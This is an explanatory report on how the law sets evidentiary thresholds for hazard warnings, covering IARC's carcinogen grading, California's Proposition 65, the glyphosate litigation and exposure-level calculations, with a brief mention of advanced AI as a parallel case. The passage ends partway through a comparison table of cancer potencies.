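# Evidentiary thresholds for mandatory hazard warnings under scientific uncertainty

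## Hazard, risk and what a warning threshold consists of

A mandatory hazard warning is a statement of danger that the law requires a business to give to people its product or activity may harm. Cigarette packets, medicine leaflets, drums of solvent and share prospectuses all carry them. The science is sometimes settled, but more often the decision to require a warning must be made when there are few studies or when competent scientists interpret the same studies differently. The law therefore needs an evidentiary threshold, a rule for how strong the evidence must be before the duty to warn begins. Legislators and courts have set very different thresholds for chemicals, medicines, pesticides and securities. They now face the same choice for advanced artificial intelligence, where experts disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility.

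### Hazard and risk

Regulators distinguish between hazard and risk, although the two words are near synonyms in everyday speech. A hazard is the capacity of something to cause harm under some conditions, however rare. Risk is the probability and size of the harm at the exposures people actually have. *Hazard vs. Risk*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), gives the example of a shark in the sea, which is a hazard, while swimming with it is a risk. The shark is still a hazard when someone stays on the beach, but it poses no risk to that person.

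Apricot stones are a good chemical example because the numbers are known. The kernel inside the stone contains amygdalin, a compound that turns into cyanide after it is eaten, and cyanide can kill at doses from 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. EFSA's *Apricot kernels pose risk of cyanide poisoning* puts the safe level for a single occasion 25 times lower. An adult can eat three small raw kernels without exceeding that level, but even one can be too many for a toddler. Some sellers promoted the kernels as a cancer-fighting food and suggested that cancer patients eat 60 a day. Sixty small kernels eaten at once would contain about twenty times the adult safe level, close to the lowest known lethal dose. The hazard is the same in each case, but the risk ranges from none, for a person who eats the fruit and throws away the stone, to possible death. A law based on hazard would require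 a label on every bag of kernels, whereas regulators applying a law based on risk would first have to find out who eats them and how many.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), bases its evaluation programme on the distinction between hazard and risk. IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. The agency identifies hazards even where the risk appears low, because low exposures may be widespread and exposure levels in many populations are unknown.

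The public often misunderstands IARC's categories, which show how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) cautions that they do not measure how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure. IARC puts processed meat in the same group as tobacco because the evidence that each causes cancer is convincing, but smoking is far more dangerous than eating bacon, as Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* explains.

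### False alarms and missed hazards

Whoever sets a threshold can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is a warning about something that turns out to be harmless, and a missed hazard, which is a real danger that nobody warned about. The United States had a clear case of each at about the same time.

The false alarm was saccharin. Studies in the 1970s found that the sweetener caused bladder tumours in rats, and from 1977 foods that contained it had to carry a warning label. According to California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), IARC had concluded by 1999 that the tumours arose through a mechanism irrelevant to humans, because rat urine differs too much from human urine in composition. President Clinton signed the law that ended the label in December 2000, according to Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin*. The warning had been required for 23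 years, and most scientists no longer believe in the danger, though some still do. *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, a statement from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), cites tumours in other organs of test animals and notes that a federal advisory board voted 4–3 against delisting as late as 1997.

One can judge a threshold only by what people knew when they applied it, so a false alarm can still have been a good decision. Kenneth Olden, who headed the federal institute that took saccharin off the national list of carcinogens, still called the original listing "a prudent, protective step" in the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*.

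The missed hazard was aspirin. Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that strikes children as they recover from flu or chickenpox, and it kills 20 to 30 percent of those who get it. An early study, *Reye's syndrome and salicylate use*, found that all seven of its patients had taken salicylates, the drug family that includes aspirin, compared with eight of 16 children in a comparison group. The study was small, but more followed, and in 1982 the Surgeon General judged the evidence strong enough to justify a warning to parents (CDC, *Surgeon General's Advisory on the Use of Salicylates and Reye Syndrome*). Manufacturers did not have to print a warning on the label until June 1986. While that requirement was still pending, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 610 children who had fallen ill since the start of 1982, of whom 175 had died; almost all had taken aspirin. Public Citizen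 was campaigning for the label, and a label would not have reached every parent. But cases fell sharply as children's use of aspirin fell, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reye’s Syndrome Cases Decline Sharply*.

No warning threshold can avoid both false alarms and missed events. Weather forecasting shows why with real numbers, because forecasters learn within the hour whether a tornado formed. Among suspicious storms, those that will produce a tornado tend to show more evidence of it than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, and the forecaster has to set the threshold somewhere in that overlap.

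After the tornadoes of spring 2011, the US National Weather Service faced calls to issue fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that false alarms then fell, but the share of tornadoes that got a warning in advance also fell, from about 70 percent in 2011 to about 50 percent in 2013–16. Forecasters had raised the threshold for issuing a warning, while their skill at telling which storms would produce tornadoes had not changed.

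Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspicious storms will produce a tornado, and that the evidence scores of the two groups each follow a bell curve, with averages 1.35 standard deviations apart (both figures come from the model that Brooks and Correia use). A warning threshold low enough to catch 70 of the tornadoes also produces about 184 false alarms. Raising the threshold until only 50 tornadoes get a warning reduces the false alarms to about 80, so forecasters avoid about 104 false alarms but miss 20 more tornadoes. Only better information reduces both kinds of error at once, and the gains of the early 1990s probably came from a new radar network.

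Whether 104 false alarms are worse than 20 missed tornadoes depends on how much harm each error does. A later section covers the formula for weighing them. The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate. According to *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, expected deaths rise by 12 to 29 percent for each one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio. The likely reason is that people stop taking shelter.

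It may take decades to learn whether a chemical is harmful, so nobody has a comparable tally for chemicals. The closest thing is Hansen and Tickner's review of past disputes, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms, including the saccharin label. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unresolved. The review is good evidence that critics cry "false alarm" too often, but weaker evidence that false alarms are rare, because it counted a case only if later science gave high confidence that the suspected danger did not exist, which excluded every unresolved dispute.

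### Four things a threshold can measure

So far "the evidence" has been a single quantity, as in the tornado model. Actual legal thresholds use at least four different quantities, and much of the disagreement over warnings comes from people having different ones in mind.

One part of a warning threshold is the strength of the evidence that a suspected hazard causes the harm at all. IARC grades this evidence using studies of people, studies of animals and research on biological mechanisms. Its grades do not measure how many people will fall ill.

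A warning threshold can also depend on how likely and how large the harm is. Proposition 65, the 1986 California law that requires warnings before exposure to listed chemicals, exempts a business from giving a cancer warning if it can show that lifetime exposure at the level in question would cause no more than one case in 100,000 people (*National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*, 9th Cir. 2023). This is often the more sensible thing to measure, but it is harder to establish scientifically because someone has to extrapolate from rats on high doses to people on tiny ones. IARC puts that sort of extrapolation outside its working groups' remit.

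A law can also make a warning depend on how far experts agree. The same case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, concerned the weedkiller glyphosate, which IARC had classified as probably carcinogenic and which most regulators considered unlikely to cause cancer. The court held that a cancer warning without a strong scientific consensus behind it is controversial, so the state has to meet a stricter test before it can force a business to give one. Agreement differs from strength of evidence, because experts can agree that the evidence is weak or split over evidence that is fairly good. Judges can assess agreement without assessing the rat studies. But interested parties can manufacture disagreement, and Hansen and Tickner point to leaked documents in which companies planned to recruit reputable scientists to do this.

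The last element of a warning threshold is who is entitled to decide. Saccharin went onto California's list in 1989 because IARC and the US National Toxicology Program had identified it as a carcinogen, and it came off in 2001 because both had changed their view. OEHHA's *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001* (2001) gives no other reason, since the law left the office no judgement of its own to make. IARC makes no recommendations about regulation, which it leaves to governments. As a result, no scientific body had to decide whether the evidence on saccharin was enough to justify a warning.

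These measures can give very different results for the same substance, as an invented example shows. Suppose that manufacturers add a preservative, tavoline, to wood varnish. Two careful studies find tumours in rats given high doses. A study of varnish workers finds slightly more cancer than expected, though smoking might explain the excess. Risk assessors estimate the extra lifetime risk of cancer at one in 20,000 for the workers and one in two million for people who occasionally varnish a shelf. Five public bodies review the file. One concludes that tavoline probably causes cancer in humans, and the other four conclude that it probably does not.

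The same data on tavoline give different results depending on what the threshold measures. Tavoline meets a threshold based on strength of evidence, since good animal data and suggestive human data would earn it one of IARC's upper grades. If the threshold is based on the size of the risk, the result depends on who uses the product. The workers' risk is five times California's threshold of one in 100,000 and the hobbyists' is one-twentieth of it, so the same tin needs a warning in the factory but not in the hardware shop. Tavoline fails a threshold based on agreement, because only one of the five bodies considers it carcinogenic. But if the statute takes its list from that body, tavoline is listed regardless of what the other four believe.

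A hazard can also combine weak evidence with a large expected harm. For example, one contested analysis might give a new dam sealant a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and flooding a city. The evidence is thin and most engineers dismiss it, but even at that probability the expected harm is far larger than the harm varnish does to hobbyists. A threshold based only on the strength of the evidence, or only on consensus, would not require a warning for the sealant.

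### Warnings, bans and duties to publish

How much evidence is enough also depends on what it is used to justify. A ban takes a product away from everyone, including people who would knowingly accept the danger. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to ban saccharin in 1977, consumers protested the loss of diet sodas, Congress blocked the ban, and the warning label took its place. Given what later happened to the evidence, that was lucky, because the rival sweetener aspartame did not reach the market until 1981. Bans can also create dangers. Nitrites in cured meat can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. In the late 1970s, US officials decided against a ban and reduced the amount of nitrite instead, which Hansen and Tickner regard as sound risk management. A warning leaves the choice with the buyer, so it can reasonably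 rest on weaker evidence than a ban.

A duty to publish data can rest on weaker evidence still. A company can release its test results without saying whether the product is dangerous, and the release is partly meant to help find out. The duty also protects fewer people directly, because hardly any shoppers read toxicology reports. Governments can also give the warning themselves. The Surgeon General advised parents about aspirin four years before manufacturers had to warn them, and the Ninth Circuit treated California's ability to spread its message without compelling sellers as a reason against the state's glyphosate warning.

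The ranking is only rough, because a frightening label can drive a product off the market almost as effectively as a ban, and a company may withdraw a product for fear of lawsuits without being ordered to. Still, a threshold that is too low for a ban may be right for a label, and one that is too low for a label may be right for disclosure.

The main regimes combine these elements differently. In the table, the CLP Regulation is the European Union's law on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals, and the EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.

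| Regime | What triggers the warning | Who decides | Does exposure count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC classification | Nothing directly; it grades the evidence that an agent can cause cancer | Working groups of scientists | No |
| California's Proposition 65 | Exposure to a chemical on the state's list | OEHHA, which for some listings must follow IARC | Yes, as an exemption that the business must prove |
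| EU CLP Regulation | Evidence that a substance meets the criteria for a class of hazard | The supplier, or the European Commission where the classification binds everyone | Largely no |
| US free speech law | Nothing; it limits the warnings that government may compel, above all disputed ones | Courts | Not directly |
| US medicines law | Reasonable evidence that a drug causes a significant harm | The manufacturer, under FDA supervision | Yes, through the harm to patients in actual use |
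| US pesticide law | A need for the warning in order to protect health or the environment | The EPA, when it approves the label | Yes |
| US securities law | Facts that a reasonable investor would consider important | The company first, then regulators and courts | No; the probability and size of the event count instead |

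## How the International Agency for Research on Cancer grades evidence

IARC cannot require warnings, but lawmakers often use its grades to decide which hazards need them, as California does for part of its Proposition 65 list. The agency publishes its evaluations in the *IARC Monographs*, a series that began in 1971. IARC's *Preamble* (2019), last revised in January of that year, sets the rules for these evaluations. Earlier classifications stand until IARC evaluates the agent again.

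### From nomination to classification

About every five years, IARC asks an advisory group what to evaluate next. Scientists, government agencies and members of the public can nominate agents, and an agent qualifies if people may be exposed to it and there is evidence to assess. IARC has therefore mostly evaluated agents that somebody already suspected, so its evaluations give little idea of how common carcinogens are among chemicals in general. Cannabis smoking is the most recent agent to go through the process. The advisers had given it high priority (IARC, 2025), and IARC announced the evaluation on 20 October 2025, about a year before the meeting.

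IARC then recruits a working group of experts who have no conflicts of interest. Candidates must declare shareholdings and other financial interests, consulting, research funding, paid expert testimony and public statements on the subject. An expert who has a conflict but also has knowledge the group needs can attend as an "invited specialist", who may join the discussion but may not write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Interested organisations may send observers. IARC publishes the participants' names about two months before the meeting so that outsiders can report undeclared conflicts, and it forbids anyone to lobby the members.

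Most members of an IARC working group have published research on the agents they judge, which critics see as a source of bias. The agency replies that specialised knowledge is valuable and that, in its decades of experience, nearly all members have been objective. It also has someone unconnected with a study lead the discussion of it. This should keep members from judging their own studies, but it can do little about a belief shared by a whole field.

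The working group generally considers only studies that are published, accepted for publication or otherwise publicly available. This restriction matters most for medicines and pesticides, because manufacturers do much of the testing and send the results to regulators in confidence. IARC invites companies to release such studies before a deadline, and the group will use them if outsiders can see enough detail to assess their quality and check for selective reporting. The policy lets anyone retrace the group's reasoning, but the group may miss good studies that regulators have read, which is one issue in the dispute over glyphosate.

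The cannabis group met in Lyon in November 2026. At these meetings, which last about eight days, subgroups first review each kind of evidence, then the whole group agrees on a classification. IARC asks for consensus, meaning broad agreement rather than unanimity, and the chair may poll the members when agreement is in doubt. On 4 December the agency announced that smoking cannabis is "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Reuters, *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says*, 2026). The 20 experts had found limited evidence of a link with testicular cancer and strong evidence that the smoke causes biological changes associated with cancer. They looked at joints, pipes and water pipes, but not at vapes, oils or extracts, so the classification does not support a warning on those products.

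### Three streams of evidence

IARC uses "limited" and "strong" as technical terms. It sorts the evidence into three streams (human studies, animal experiments and research on mechanisms) and grades each separately before combining them.

Most of the human evidence comes from cohort studies, which follow exposed and unexposed people over time, and case–control studies, which compare people who have a cancer with similar people who do not. Both can mislead. The result may be due to chance, or to bias in how the researchers chose people or measured their exposure. It may also be due to confounding, where something else that goes along with the exposure causes the cancer. IARC's definitions depend on how far the working group can rule these out:

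- Evidence is *sufficient* if studies show a positive association between the agent and cancer, and the group has ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence.
- It is *limited* if a causal explanation of the association is credible, but the group cannot rule out those other explanations with reasonable confidence.
- It is *inadequate* if the studies are too poor, too inconsistent or too imprecise to support a conclusion either way, or if there are no studies.

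No fixed number of studies makes evidence "sufficient", although one study of one population is almost never enough. "Inadequate" covers both agents that nobody has studied in people and agents that many researchers have studied with conflicting results.

Evidence from animal studies is normally sufficient if the agent increases malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-run study can be enough if the increase occurs in both sexes. Evidence is limited if, for example, it comes from only one experiment that does not meet this standard, or if the tumours are all benign. It is inadequate if there are no data or if the studies have major flaws.

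IARC relies on animal studies because most known human carcinogens that scientists have adequately tested in animals cause cancer in at least one species. IARC acknowledges that this pattern does not prove that whatever causes cancer in animals will cause it in people, but it considers that link biologically plausible and assumes it unless there is good evidence against it. Using this assumption to set a threshold means accepting some false alarms in order to miss fewer hazards.

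Mechanistic evidence concerns what an agent does inside the body. Working groups check for ten "key characteristics" that known human carcinogens tend to have, such as damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation or suppressing the immune system. Some of these are stronger evidence than others. Many harmless substances cause oxidative stress, a kind of chemical wear on cells, so IARC advises caution when oxidative stress is the only characteristic present.

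Mechanistic evidence is strong if results agree across several experimental systems, usually with many studies in mammals. It is limited if the experiments cover a narrow range or contain unexplained inconsistencies, and inadequate if there are few data, doubts about the studies or negative results. Strong evidence carries the most weight if it comes from exposed people, less if it comes from cultured human cells, and the least if it comes from other experimental systems. Strong evidence can also lead to a lower classification if it shows that the tumours in animals arise through a mechanism that does not operate in humans, which is why the agency lowered its classification of saccharin.

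### How the streams combine

The table lists every combination of evidence that leads to each group. The agent counts come from IARC's database on 23 July 2026, before IARC added cannabis smoking to Group 2A. "Less than sufficient" means limited or inadequate. Some of the examples predate the 2019 rules.

| Group | Human studies | Animal experiments | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, carcinogenic (135 agents) | Sufficient | Any | Any | Tobacco smoking |
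| 1 | Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | PFOA, used in making non-stick coatings |
| 2A, probably carcinogenic (98) | Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or other experimental systems, limited or inadequate | Atrazine |
| 2A | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | TCPP |
| 2A | Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Cannabis smoking |
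| 2A | Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with members in Group 1 or 2A | – |
| 2B, possibly carcinogenic (329) | Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Aspartame |
| 2B | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only, limited or inadequate | Vinclozolin |
| 2B | Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Cumyl hydroperoxide |
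| 2B | Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | – |
| 3, not classifiable (498) | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Saccharin |
| 3 | All other combinations | | | Coffee |

Three findings count towards Groups 2A and 2B: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that the agent has the key characteristics of carcinogens. One finding normally puts an agent in 2B, and two put it in 2A if at least one comes from people or human cells. For example, a hypothetical varnish preservative would qualify for 2A if it had sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in humans, such as a slight excess of cancer among workers. The working group can depart from the scheme in exceptional cases if it explains why.

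Two recent sets of evaluations show how much a classification can depend on evidence from humans or human cells. *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (2025) summarises a review of three pesticides, all of which had sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in experimental systems. Atrazine and alachlor also had limited evidence in humans and went into 2A, while vinclozolin had none and went into 2B. IARC (2026) reports that a working group at the next meeting evaluated the flame retardant TCPP and the industrial chemical butyraldehyde. Both caused cancer in animals and had strong mechanistic evidence, but the mechanistic evidence on TCPP came from human cells, so TCPP went into 2A and butyraldehyde into 2B.

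A warning law that starts at 2A would therefore cover TCPP and leave out butyraldehyde because of the kind of cells researchers used. That is defensible, since results in human cells are a better guide to what happens in people. But a chemical can also stay below the threshold because nobody has yet funded tests in human cells.

### What the groups leave out

In IARC's scheme, "probably carcinogenic" means that the evidence is stronger than for "possibly carcinogenic". Neither term has a numerical meaning, so "probably" does not mean that the chance of an agent causing cancer is above 50 percent.

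Processed meat joined tobacco smoking in Group 1 in 2015, although the risks are very different. The agency's experts concluded that each 50 grams eaten daily, roughly one hot dog, raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 percent. In a country where four people in 100 would otherwise get bowel cancer in their lifetime, eating that much every day would add less than one case per 100 people. A smoker is 15 to 30 times as likely to get lung cancer as a non-smoker, an increase of at least 1,400 percent. WHO cites estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million from smoking.

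If a law required the same warning on bacon and cigarettes because both are in Group 1, the warning would be accurate about the evidence, but most shoppers would think it described how dangerous the products are. As the 18 percent figure shows, working groups can report how risk rises with exposure when human studies have measured it, but this does not affect which group they choose.

The sweetener aspartame illustrates the same problem lower down the scale. In July 2023 IARC put it in Group 2B, on limited evidence of a link with liver cancer in people. On the same day the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, which WHO runs with the UN's food agency, announced that it saw no reason to change its acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the amount people can consume every day of their lives without appreciable risk. For a 70-kilogram adult the limit is 2,800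 milligrams a day. A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams, so exceeding the limit would take more than nine to 14 cans a day.

The two announcements were about different questions, although many people thought they contradicted each other. IARC had asked whether there was any credible evidence that aspartame can cause cancer, and found some, though chance, bias or confounding might explain it. The food committee had asked whether people should consume less, and found the evidence of harm unconvincing. Shoppers mainly want to know whether to consume less, and Group 2B, whose 329 agents include whole-leaf extract of aloe vera, is little help in deciding that.

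### When the evidence changes

In 1991 IARC classified coffee as possibly carcinogenic because several studies had linked it with bladder cancer. In 2016 a new working group, with far more studies available, moved it to Group 3. The group concluded that some of the earlier studies had probably not allowed properly for smoking, which causes bladder cancer and is more common among heavy coffee drinkers. For several other cancers, including those of the breast and prostate, it found evidence that coffee does not cause them. Mechanistic research can also lead to a downgrade, as it did for saccharin and for the weedkiller amitrole, which is listed in Group 3 with a note to that effect (IARC, 2019).

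Other agents have gone the opposite way. IARC put acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics and synthetic fibres, in 2B in 1998. According to AIHA (2025), the American association of workplace health specialists, IARC has now concluded that it causes lung cancer. A law requiring warnings for everything in 2B would have produced a false alarm about coffee lasting about a quarter of a century, but it would also have warned workers about acrylonitrile 26 years before IARC reached its conclusion. A 2B classification can precede either outcome, though two cases don't show which is more common.

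Clearing an agent is much harder than downgrading it. For IARC to find that human studies suggest an agent does not cause a given cancer, several high-quality studies must cover the full range of exposures and all show no association. Cancer can take more than 20 years to appear, so studies in which much less than about 30 years passed between exposure and diagnosis do not count towards this finding. Until 2019, IARC had a Group 4 for agents that are "probably not carcinogenic". It contained one agent out of 998 when IARC had published 117 volumes.

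IARC then abolished Group 4, and the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, complained. Working groups may now add a sentence to a Group 3 evaluation saying that the agent is well studied and shows no carcinogenic activity. I think the complaint is fair, although the manufacturers have an obvious interest.

Group 3 now includes both substances that nobody has tested properly and substances that have shown no sign of causing cancer in any test, and the list does not distinguish between them.

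### The dispute over hazard-only grading

Some toxicologists want to replace the whole approach. In *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded and serve neither science nor society*, Boobis and colleagues (2016) trace IARC's scheme, and the similar one in EU law, to a 1970s belief that chemicals divide neatly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Carcinogens in fact differ greatly in potency and in how they act, and a scheme that ignores dose puts processed meat in the same category as mustard gas. Boobis and colleagues blame such schemes for health scares, the loss of useful products and public spending on needless research. They propose an internationally agreed method for assessing hazard, dose and exposure together.

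The best-known defence of IARC had appeared a year earlier. In *IARC Monographs: 40 Years of Evaluating Carcinogenic Hazards to Humans* (2015), Neil Pearce and more than a hundred other scientists answered critics who accused working groups of overlooking weaknesses in studies and of bias towards finding carcinogens. Pearce and colleagues examined the procedures and found the accusations unconvincing. They argued that individual scientists will always disagree with some evaluations, and that this does not show the process has failed.

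These arguments are only partly about the same question. Pearce and colleagues defended the way IARC grades evidence, whereas Boobis and colleagues doubt that a grade is useful without a dose, however carefully experts assign it. The critics are surely right on the narrower point about communication. Even the title of the series referred to "carcinogenic risks" until 2019, when IARC changed the phrase to "carcinogenic hazards" to match what the programme does.

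Their remedy is hard to apply because it needs data that often do not exist. The classification of TCPP rests on studies of animals and human cells, so any estimate of the risk to people who sit on a treated sofa could easily be wrong by a large factor. If scientists had to produce such an estimate before calling anything a carcinogen, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more hazards. It seems better to publish the hazard finding first and to be clear that it is only the first step.

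IARC leaves regulation to governments and describes its evaluations as only one part of the information they need. But the *Preamble* states that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either directly or through a risk assessment. In a brochure for its American supporters, IARC (2026) lists help with federal and state action on carcinogens among the programme's benefits.

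The US government has become less receptive to IARC. In 2026 the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services issued the *Joint Statement on the Preeminence of the U.S. Government Regulating Health Risks*, which concerned IARC's role in regulatory decisions. CropLife America (2026), the pesticide industry's trade association, welcomed the statement and argued that hazard classifications that don't fully account for real exposure should not drive American policy. This objection is reasonable against a law that copies IARC's list and requires a warning at any dose, but much weaker against one that uses the list to choose which substances to examine and then considers people's actual exposure to each.

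## How California's Proposition 65 turns a classification into a warning

California copies part of IARC's list into law without reviewing the science, but it exempts businesses that can prove the exposure they cause is small enough. Voters passed Proposition 65 by ballot initiative, which stated that state agencies had failed to protect them. The law requires businesses with ten or more employees to give warnings and forbids them to discharge listed chemicals into sources of drinking water. The duty to warn applies only to knowing exposures and begins 12 months after a chemical is listed. The list also includes chemicals that cause birth defects and other reproductive harm. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, counted more than 850 chemicals on it.

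### Four routes onto the list

A chemical needs to qualify by only one of four routes, which OEHHA's *How chemicals are added to the Proposition 65 list* describes:

- **Labor Code.** The list must include the chemicals that a section of California's Labor Code identifies by reference to IARC.
- **State's qualified experts.** Two committees of scientists, one for cancer and one for reproductive harm, can list a chemical if they find that valid testing has "clearly shown" the harm.
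- **Authoritative bodies.** The committees have designated five organisations whose formal findings count: the EPA, the FDA, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the National Toxicology Program and IARC.
- **Formal labelling.** If a state or federal agency already requires a label saying that a chemical causes cancer or reproductive harm, California lists it. Most of these chemicals are prescription drugs.

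Only the committees make a new scientific judgement on California's behalf. On the authoritative-bodies route, OEHHA checks whether the other organisation's documents meet criteria in the state's regulations. IARC's findings can lead to a chemical being listed through either this route or the Labor Code route. The Labor Code route leaves OEHHA the least discretion.

### Which IARC classifications count

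The Labor Code section predates Proposition 65 and deals with hazardous substances in workplaces. It covers substances that IARC lists as "human or animal carcinogens". But the governor's first Proposition 65 list, in February 1987, had only 26 carcinogens, all known to cause cancer in people. A citizens' group sued, and in 1989 an appeal court ruled that known animal carcinogens belonged on the list too.

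The courts settled how much evidence makes a carcinogen "known" in a case over OEHHA's 2009 proposal to list styrene, which is used to make plastics, and vinyl acetate, another industrial chemical. IARC had put both in Group 2B, with limited evidence from animals for each. The human evidence was limited for styrene and inadequate for vinyl acetate. OEHHA argued that any chemical its statute identified by reference was by definition "known" to cause cancer. A styrene trade group and a vinyl acetate manufacturer sued.

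The challengers won in the California Court of Appeal's *Styrene v. Ofc. of Environ. Health Hazard* (2012). The judges relied heavily on the pamphlet that voters had received in 1986, which promised warnings about chemicals "not merely suspected, but known" to cause cancer. They held that a Group 2B classification does not qualify a chemical unless IARC has found sufficient evidence in humans or in animals. The two sides in a 1989 case had agreed to treat "sufficient" as meaning "known" so that the court could interpret IARC's monographs. IARC itself does not use the term "known carcinogen".

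*Update to Final Statement of Reasons* explains that OEHHA later wrote the ruling into its regulations. The resulting test does not follow IARC's groups. Vinclozolin and aspartame are both in Group 2B, but only vinclozolin meets the test, because there is sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals. TCPP and butyraldehyde both meet it, although IARC put one in 2A and the other in 2B. An agent in 2A can still fail if its classification rests on limited evidence in humans and strong evidence about mechanisms.

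Requiring "sufficient" evidence is a workable line, but it gives no weight to mechanistic research or to human studies that fall short of that standard. "Known" is also a strong word for a chemical whose only sufficient evidence comes from rodents. The styrene industry's victory was temporary, since OEHHA listed styrene by another route in 2016.

Once IARC has found sufficient evidence, listing is a ministerial act, meaning that the official has no discretion. OEHHA allows 30 days for public comment, but only on whether IARC has made the finding, not on the underlying science. A court has also ordered the office to list such chemicals without waiting for IARC to publish the full monograph, so a chemical can be listed before outsiders can read the complete reasoning.

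### The challenge over glyphosate

Glyphosate was the hardest test of this arrangement, because California's own scientists at OEHHA had assessed it in 1997 and 2007 and both times found no evidence that it causes cancer. In 2015 IARC put it in Group 2A, citing sufficient evidence in animals, and OEHHA announced that it would list the chemical. Monsanto, the manufacturer, and several farming associations sued in January 2016. They objected that an unelected foreign body was deciding which chemicals the state "knows" to cause cancer.

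The California Court of Appeal's *Monsanto Company v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018) rejected every argument. California's constitution forbids ballot initiatives from giving powers to a named private corporation, but IARC is an agency that governments created and run. The more serious objection concerned delegation. California lawmakers may let someone else establish the facts on which a law depends if they decide the basic policy themselves, give adequate direction and include safeguards against abuse. The court held that voters had decided the policy, to warn people about carcinogens, and that IARC only determined which chemicals it applied to.

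Monsanto also argued that IARC now had a veto over OEHHA's scientists. The court replied that voters had deliberately adopted an inclusive law. Each route to listing is enough by itself, so one body's finding puts a chemical on the list even if all the others disagree.

Because a finding by any one of the five authoritative bodies is enough, California accepts more false alarms than any one of them would, in return for fewer missed hazards. Suppose, for illustration, that all five bodies examine every chemical, and that each wrongly classifies 5 percent of the harmless ones as carcinogens and misses 30 percent of the real carcinogens. If their errors were independent, a list that required only one finding would include about 23 percent of the harmless chemicals and miss only about 0.2 percent of the carcinogens. Real scientific bodies read many of the same studies and so share many of the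 same errors, which makes both effects smaller but does not reverse them.

The California Court of Appeal relied mainly on the exposure exemption as a safeguard against arbitrary IARC findings. The judges reasoned that businesses could still avoid the duty to warn by proving that their products posed no significant risk. They added that IARC's reputation and funding depend on sound science. Monsanto's criticisms of the glyphosate working group were therefore irrelevant, and the court did not have to weigh them. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case in August 2018, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018). The foundation had filed a brief supporting Monsanto.

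The ruling is persuasive on who may decide, but it relies heavily on the exemption. The judges described the exemption as a way for companies to disprove IARC's findings, yet the usual calculation assumes that the chemical causes cancer and works out how much of it is tolerable, so a company convinced that glyphosate is harmless still has to show that its customers absorb little of it.

### Calculating the exposure level

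OEHHA converts the exempt lifetime risk, one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people, into a daily amount called the no significant risk level:

**Level in milligrams per day = (10⁻⁵ × 70 kg) ÷ cancer potency**

The 10⁻⁵ is the exempt risk, and 70 kilograms is the assumed weight of an adult. Cancer potency is the extra lifetime risk of cancer for each milligram of the chemical that a person takes in per kilogram of body weight per day. A more potent chemical therefore has a lower level.

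The hard part is determining the potency. For glyphosate, OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* takes it from a two-year study in which four groups of 50 male mice were fed daily doses of 0, 100, 300 and 1,000 milligrams per kilogram. Four mice in the highest-dose group developed a cancer of the blood vessels, and none in the other groups did. California's rules call for the most sensitive study of sufficient quality, and OEHHA judged that this study met that standard.

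OEHHA then fitted a standard curve to the results, in which the probability of a tumour at dose *d* is

**p(d) = β₀ + (1 − β₀) × (1 − exp[−(β₁d + β₂d² + …)])**

Here β₀ is the probability of a tumour without exposure, and the other coefficients describe how the risk rises with dose. The office used the curve to estimate the dose that gives 5 percent of mice an extra tumour. To be cautious, it took the lower end of the statistical range for that dose, about 557 milligrams per kilogram per day. Dividing 0.05 by this dose gives a potency in mice of 0.0000897.

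To estimate the human potency, OEHHA multiplied the mouse potency by the fourth root of the ratio of human to mouse body weight. A 70-kilogram person weighs about 2,333 times as much as a 30-gram mouse, and the fourth root of 2,333 is about 7. The human potency is therefore about 0.00062.

Acrylamide, an industrial chemical that also forms in some foods during cooking, is far more potent. OEHHA's *Acrylamide Briefing Binder* (2003) shows that the state adopted the EPA's 1989 estimate of 4.5. The same formula then gives very different levels:

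| | Glyphosate | Acrylamide |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer potency, per mg/kg per day | 0.00062 | 4.5 |
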